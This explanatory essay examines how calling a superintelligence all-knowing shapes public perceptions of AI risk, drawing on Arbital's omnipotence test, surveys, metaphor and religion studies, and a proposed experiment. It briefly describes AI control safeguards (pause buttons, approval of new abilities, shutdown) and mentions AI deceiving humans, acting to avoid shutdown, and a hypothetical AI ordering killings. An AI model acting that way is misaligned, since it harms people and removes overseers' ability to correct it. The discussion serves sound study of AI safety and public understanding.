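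Steering is harder when others are also trying to steer. A third participant noted that people who can observe and react quickly may cancel out a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design. The word "steering" can also suggest that an AI has one fixed goal. Amodei disputes this and reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex than a machine that pursues a single narrow goal. An AI with changeable or conflicting goals could still do a lot of damage, but people who expected it to pursue only one might not anticipate that damage.

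### The omnipotence test

Although no AI could be all-knowing and all-powerful, imagining one can help engineers look for faults. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in April 2016, asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any possible outcome. If the AI would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if they think the real AI will never be so powerful. A design that fails the test is safe only while the AI remains ignorant or weak.

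Suppose that programmers plan to watch an AI and press a pause button if it becomes unexpectedly capable. This works only if its abilities grow slowly enough for them to notice and react, so it would fail if the AI suddenly became omnipotent. A better design would have the AI detect any new ability and stop until someone had approved its use. Similarly, an AI that may do anything not on a list of forbidden actions becomes more dangerous as it discovers new options, while one that may do only what people have approved does not.

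Arbital compares this with a rocket whose software would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, NASA would conclude that the software handled some general case badly, and would fix it.

According to Arbital, an AI can pass the test by recognising that something strange has happened and shutting itself down. It does not have to make good use of unlimited power, and there may be no safe way to do so. Designers can still estimate what a real AI could do and add barriers, such as a room that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defence in case the design itself is unsafe.

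An obvious objection is that effort spent on an impossible case could have gone into likely ones. The planets may line up one day, but no AI will ever be omnipotent. Bridge engineers do not ask what would happen under an infinite load, since every bridge would fail and the answer would not help them choose which one to build. A commenter on Arbital's page made a narrower version of this objection about AI systems with several parts. The commenter wrote that it would be nice if such a system stayed safe even when one part became omniscient and the others did not, but that this seemed "pretty ambitious". The commenter added that whether it was worth the effort depended on how likely large differences in ability were, and that designers might be able to say fairly precisely how large a difference would be safe. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and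 then limit that part or shut down.

The bridge comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers know roughly how heavy lorries can be, while nobody knows how capable a future AI will become. The test is most useful when nobody has a good estimate of the AI's ability and the safeguard imposes little burden, as an automatic pause might. It is less useful when designers can measure the relevant ability and leave a wide margin, or when passing the test would require the AI to stop so often that people switched to a less careful one.

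## How audiences understand an all-knowing AI

Engineers who use the omnipotence test know that the all-powerful machine in it is imaginary. People who hear at a public talk that a superintelligence could answer any question aren't told that such a machine is imaginary, so they have to decide for themselves how literally to take the claim and what kind of machine to picture. Two people in the same audience could leave with opposite ideas about the danger.

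### Five ways to hear the same claim

| What the listener pictures | What this suggests about risk | What this suggests about control |
|---|---|---|
| A very good search engine | The risks are familiar ones, such as wrong answers and lost jobs. | People already know how to use it, and can close the window when they have finished. |
| A god | It will bring salvation or ruin, with little in between. | Nobody could control it, so people can only hope that it is kind. |
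| A harmless adviser | The danger comes from people who misuse its answers. | It does nothing until someone asks, and nobody has to ask. |
| An authority to trust | The main danger is that people will ignore its advice. | Overruling it would be a mistake. |
| Science fiction | There is nothing to worry about. | Rules would be a waste of time. |

An AI pictured as a search engine or an adviser waits for questions, though the adviser is much more powerful. People who picture an adviser may accept everything enthusiasts claim about its intelligence and still see no reason to fear that it will act by itself. Those who picture a god may be terrified but see no point in safety research, because they think no safeguard could hold it.

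Careful listeners who notice that "it can answer any question" is literally false may also dismiss the weaker claim that AI could far outdo people.

Anyone can work out these readings from the words alone, but learning how common they are requires asking people. Researchers have mostly asked about AI in general, not about superintelligence.

### What Americans compare AI with

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction (including films such as *The Terminator*), and 3% named search engines (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Most chatbots wait for someone to type, so people who imagine superintelligence as a better chatbot may well picture a harmless adviser. This is a guess, because the question did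 not mention superintelligence.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected much richer answers by asking 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ...", between May 2023 and August 2024. They removed unusable answers, including some that ChatGPT had probably written, and used software and their own judgement to sort most of the remaining 11,800 or so into 20 groups. Six are especially relevant here.

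| AI is like... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |

A few participants came up with the idea of an all-knowing AI themselves. One compared AI to a god because "It knows everything", and another to a professor who "always has the answer". But only about 12 people a month compared AI to a god, so the increase is based on very few answers.

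Cheng and colleagues also used language software to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, average warmth rose by 41% and average competence fell by 8%. Americans apparently came to see AI as friendlier but no closer to knowing everything.

These answers describe the public's first encounter with chatbots. By February 2026, 44% of adults had heard a lot about chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues at Pew. Familiarity could make AI seem less godlike, because people see its mistakes, or more godlike, because it can do more. Comparing these answers with Pew's results can't show which happened, because Pew asked about a technology and not a metaphor.

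Even the word "AI" causes confusion. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* contrasts two polls from 2025. In one, Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs. In the other, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. The article attributes the difference to what people think "AI" means. But the polls also asked different questions, and someone can think a technology's benefits outweigh its costs without being excited about it. If people disagree about what "AI" means after years of using it, they probably disagree even more about "superintelligence", which nobody has used.

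### Whether people treat AI as an authority

In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 US adult citizens, 44% thought AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought AI was better and 28% thought it was worse. On questions that require creativity, 25% preferred AI and 37% preferred humans. So people rate AI differently depending on the kind of question. Many think it is good at facts, which fits the idea of a search engine better than that of an all-knowing god.

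Thinking that AI knows more facts than people is also different from trusting it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 3% thought they could trust it almost all of the time. Yet 20% had used AI for medical advice and 15% for personal advice, so some people consult AI without fully trusting it.

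These polls are about the AI that people know today. Someone who distrusts chatbots because they make mistakes might readily trust a machine described as never making any. Describing AI as omniscient could therefore remove the reason people now have for checking its answers.

Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI with a god trusted it more than others did, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender, ethnicity and how much people used AI. People who compared it with a thief trusted it less. Age, gender and the other background factors explained 12% of the differences in trust. The metaphors explained another 3%, and how human, warm and competent they made AI seem explained 6% more, which left most of the differences unexplained.

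Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate picture than "genie" or "god", and they advise designers and leaders to be careful with such language. This advice is sensible if metaphors create trust, but changing the vocabulary would achieve little if people choose flattering metaphors because they already trust AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which came first. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "AI is like a god" may have affected their answers.

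### What people think of superhuman AI once someone defines it

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults. The survey defined "superhuman AI" much as others define superintelligence, and gave examples such as scientific discovery, self-improvement and planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations". Participants therefore read about a system that can act as well as answer questions.

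Two thirds of respondents (67%) thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build such AI. When asked about reasons not to build it, 66% thought the risk of it becoming impossible to control was a good one, and 66% thought the same of the risk of human extinction. These reasons were given in the survey, so the results do not show which ones people would have thought of unprompted.

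Few participants dismissed superhuman AI as science fiction. About 67% expected someone to develop it, while 23% expected governments or technical obstacles to prevent it. But participants had read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, which makes any technology sound more realistic.

The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most advanced AI, published the survey results. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that 64% of adults want superhuman AI held back until it is proven safe and controllable, or never built. The institute has an obvious interest in this finding. The result might also have been different if the survey's definition had described a machine that answers any question and does nothing else.

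Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. Knowing more about AI may make people more worried, but the quiz may also have partly measured worry. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to give those answers.

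None of these surveys asked people what they think "superintelligence" means. The most direct evidence about the omniscience framing comes from research on religion, because billions of people are already familiar with the idea of an all-knowing being.

### AI and God

Religious language about AI is older than chatbots. *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) studied tweets whose writers used that phrase when software seemed to have brought them good luck. One traveller felt blessed after getting an empty row on a long flight. *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (Evolvi, 2023) takes such language as evidence against disenchantment, the theory that modern life drives out magic and religion. It is hard to know how seriously the writers meant it. Someone who thanks the "parking gods" for a space, for example, is probably joking. The tweets also describe an algorithm that brings good luck without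 anyone asking it a question.

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, described eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations when something had brought God to mind, on matters from films and food to investments and dental treatment. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for this.

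Other researchers then failed to reproduce the effect. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments but not the other three. FORRT's online record of repeated studies, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists the attempt as a failure. It gives effects of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright pointed to how closely participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either might matter, but for now the original finding is too doubtful to rely on.

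AI might also influence religion. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI had weaker religious conviction afterward. If AI competes with God in people's minds, calling it all-knowing could offend some believers and tempt others.

Religious people do not seem to avoid AI's advice. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September about how often they prayed or attended services and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The more religiously active people were, the more often they asked a chatbot, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Squaring these correlations shows that religious activity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often they asked.

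Zheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots may appeal to believers partly because, like deities, they seem "quasi-omniscient". Their results give this idea only limited support. Religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask for moral advice more often in general, including from friends and family. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for about a fifth of this link in each survey. In the second survey, religious activity no longer clearly predicted that view once the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics. The researchers did not ask participants how much they thought chatbots know.

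### Would people worship a superintelligence?

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people may come to see a superintelligence as omniscient whether or not it is. He begins with pocket calculators. Nobody checks a calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, even if it cost a dollar and has no brand name. Uyar expects a superintelligence to earn the same trust on almost every subject. The argument then goes roughly like this:

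1. The machine solves a major crisis, such as a famine or a pandemic.
2. People conclude that it is nearly always right, and give it more authority.
3. Politicians let it make the hardest decisions, which spares them the blame.
4. People lose the habit of questioning it, and eventually the ability.

Uyar calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". He imagines a machine that has prevented wars and then names 100 people to be killed for the good of future generations. People who had stopped asking questions might assume the machine knows something they don't.

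Uyar offers an argument rather than a study, and the comparison with calculators has a weakness. People can check a calculator against a second one or with pencil and paper, and its record covers exactly the task they use it for. An AI's success at ending a famine would be much weaker evidence that it has good judgement about whom to kill. The low trust reported in the Quinnipiac poll also suggests that people do not give AI authority just because it is impressive. But Uyar's argument concerns a machine with a far better record than today's AI, and people have often obeyed leaders after a single great success.

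If Uyar is right, a long run of good answers would produce blind trust even if nobody called the machine all-knowing, so the omniscience framing is not the main cause of the danger. The framing could still make blind trust develop sooner by persuading people to trust the machine before its answers had proved reliable. Uyar recommends teaching critical thinking, making AI's decisions transparent and preventing any one company from owning the technology, though he doubts these measures would be enough.

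A theologian might object that omniscience is the wrong attribute to worry about. Kuznetsov (2026), in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI's command of data resembles omniscience, but calls it a "mirror" that reflects what humans have made and has no consciousness, faith or hope. He warns that people may still make it an idol, as they once worshipped the sun or thunder. AI also learns about people through surveillance, so it may know someone intimately without caring about them as God would.

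Religions that describe God as all-knowing usually also describe God as good. A listener who hears that an AI is "all-knowing" may assume without noticing that it is good too, though knowing the answers doesn't make a machine kind. In the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, "god" was among the warmer comparisons, which is slight evidence of this association. Other listeners may think of a God who judges and punishes.

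Some religious leaders have objected to the picture of AI as all-knowing. Zheng and colleagues mention that Pope Leo XIV warned in 2026 against relying on an AI oracle. Catholic.com had earlier launched an AI "priest" and removed its clerical title within two days after a public backlash.

### The god scenario

A scenario can shape how people think about AI even if they do not believe it. In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), Michael Wulfsohn, who had worked with the research group AI Impacts, described being captivated by a "god scenario" in which a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly and has complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below 50%, yet he kept thinking about it and barely considered other possibilities, such as slow progress or humans staying in control.

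Wulfsohn said the subject had this hold on him because he liked science fiction, valued intelligence highly and had first read about it in a gripping blog post. He had also learned in his profession to worry about unlikely but serious threats. That habit is usually sensible, but it works badly with a machine that can do anything. If people weigh a risk by multiplying its size by its probability, an unlimited harm outweighs every limited one, however unlikely the unlimited harm is.

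Arguments against the scenario did not free him from it, and he still thought it a real possibility. It helped to work on something else. His research treated AI safety as a problem of international cooperation, which forced him to imagine other futures in detail. Reading mainstream articles also helped, even though he mostly disagreed with their arguments. By the time he wrote the essay, he worried most that several powerful countries would gain advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it, leaving today's political problems unsolved.

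Wulfsohn's account is one person's recollection, so it can't show how common the experience is. One commenter described something similar after first learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky's writings. Another wrote that most people working on the problem did not believe in an extreme version of the scenario, but that many people on the edges of the field did not realise this. The discussion took place in 2018, before the public had real chatbots to think about. Anyone who measured only stated probabilities would have missed the effect on Wulfsohn, because his probabilities were reasonable even though the scenario had captured his attention.

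Wulfsohn thought the god scenario could help efforts to make AI safe by attracting enthusiastic people, as it had attracted him. But he thought it could also harm those efforts, because it can seem bizarre to everyone else and make it harder for politicians to support them.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint about research on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent disaster. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, and many papers that described AI as if it were a person. They argue that dramatic scenarios distract regulators from existing harms, and they want more attention to who owns AI and how institutions use it. They gathered the papers in September 2024, before AI's largest recent gains.

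Bareis and colleagues are right that vividness is not evidence, but an exaggerated story about a machine does not make a more modest warning false. Public concern may also be less limited than the complaint about distraction implies. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and almost exactly as many thought the same about extinction. Still, survey respondents can easily select both concerns, whereas a parliament has limited time to debate AI.

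### In defence of an extreme picture

Describing superintelligence as omniscient may be justified, despite the inaccuracy, if no milder description makes people feel how large the gap in ability could be. "It would exceed human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" is more accurate than "it could answer any question", but few people would repeat it in conversation. Physics teachers accept a similar inaccuracy when they draw atoms as tiny solar systems, and many students later learn the better theory.

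The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* shows the demand for a vivid picture. Its author had heard many logical arguments about the risk and felt almost nothing. The post compares these arguments to an odourless gas, which people fail to avoid until someone adds a smell. The author wants a description that is as frightening as standing in a lion's enclosure but doesn't require a long book or a television series.

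But the post is also evidence against extreme descriptions. Its author complains that a "limitlessly-better-than-you'll-ever-be" entity is too vague for anyone to respond to emotionally. The author finds comparisons with the chess program Stockfish or with financial markets concrete but too narrow, and generalising from them to every human activity seems so exaggerated that people laugh. People can also think of such systems as tools, like a calculator, which nobody fears.

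"It can answer any question" is more concrete than "limitlessly better" because listeners can think of a question they would like to ask. It therefore conveys well how useful such a machine might be. It conveys much less of the loss of control that the post's author wanted to feel, because listeners imagine themselves asking the questions, and a machine that only answered them would not seem frightening.

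One commenter recommended Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, in which humans are faster and cleverer than the beings who control their world. The commenter imagined a space agency that could send one command a month to a distant robot, surrounded by aliens who experienced each month as a thirtieth of a second. The post's author had seen a film of the story and found that it made superintelligence easier to grasp, but had then forgotten about it. Another commenter preferred to keep some intellectual distance, because feeling the full danger would only be depressing.

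### An experiment that would test the framing

Psychologists have shown that a metaphor can change what people want done about a problem. Cheng and colleagues recount that people who thought of crime as a virus tended to favour rehabilitation, while those who thought of it as a beast preferred harsher punishment. None of the AI studies described above compared "it can answer any question" with another description in this way, but a similar experiment could.

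Every participant would first read this sentence: "Some companies are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI that would far exceed people at virtually all mental tasks." A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of five groups.

| Group | Additional sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | "It could answer any question." |
| 3 | "It could answer many questions that defeat the best human experts." |
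| 4 | "It could carry out any task." |
| 5 | "It could carry out many tasks that defeat the best human experts." |

The omniscience framing describes a machine that has unlimited ability but only answers questions, and this design tests the effects of those two features separately. Comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 3 and 5 would show the effect of describing the machine's ability as unlimited, and comparing groups 2 and 3 with groups 4 and 5 would show the effect of describing a machine that answers instead of one that acts.

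The researchers would then measure several outcomes:

- **The picture.** Participants describe the machine in their own words. Assistants who do not know which sentence each person read sort the descriptions into search engine, god, adviser, authority, science fiction or something else.
- **The inferences.** Participants mark statements as true or false, such as "It would do nothing unless someone asked", "It could be wrong" and "Whoever owned it could achieve anything they wanted". The last of these tests whether people make the four-step inference unprompted.
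- **Risk and control.** Participants estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that the machine would cause serious harm and the chance that people could switch it off.
- **Trust.** Participants choose between the machine's advice and a doctor's when the two disagree.
- **Interest.** Participants say whether anyone will ever build such a machine, and can choose to read a short article about AI safety or skip it.

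A month later, the researchers would ask how often participants had thought about the machine, which might reveal the kind of preoccupation Wulfsohn described. They would also repeat the main questions, since opinions that change during an experiment often revert.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

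people, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. With 800 people in each group, or 4,000 in all, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.14 between any two groups. For the comparisons that combine two groups on each side, it could detect about 0.10, which most researchers would consider small.

If the defenders of the extreme picture are right, people who read "any" should estimate a larger gap in ability than people who read "many", without being more likely to call the machine impossible. If the framing makes AI sound like a harmless adviser, people in group 2 should be more confident than those in group 4 that humans could switch it off. Both could be true, and a speaker would then have to choose between conveying how large the gap is and how hard the AI would be to control.

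The researchers could score the statements that have clear answers, such as whether a superintelligence could be wrong, and rate a description higher if it leads to more correct answers. They should not treat the most frightening description as the best one, because experts disagree about the chance of serious harm, and a higher or lower estimate would show only that the wording influenced people. A second team should then repeat the experiment, since eight experiments by one team did not settle whether thinking about God makes people trust AI.
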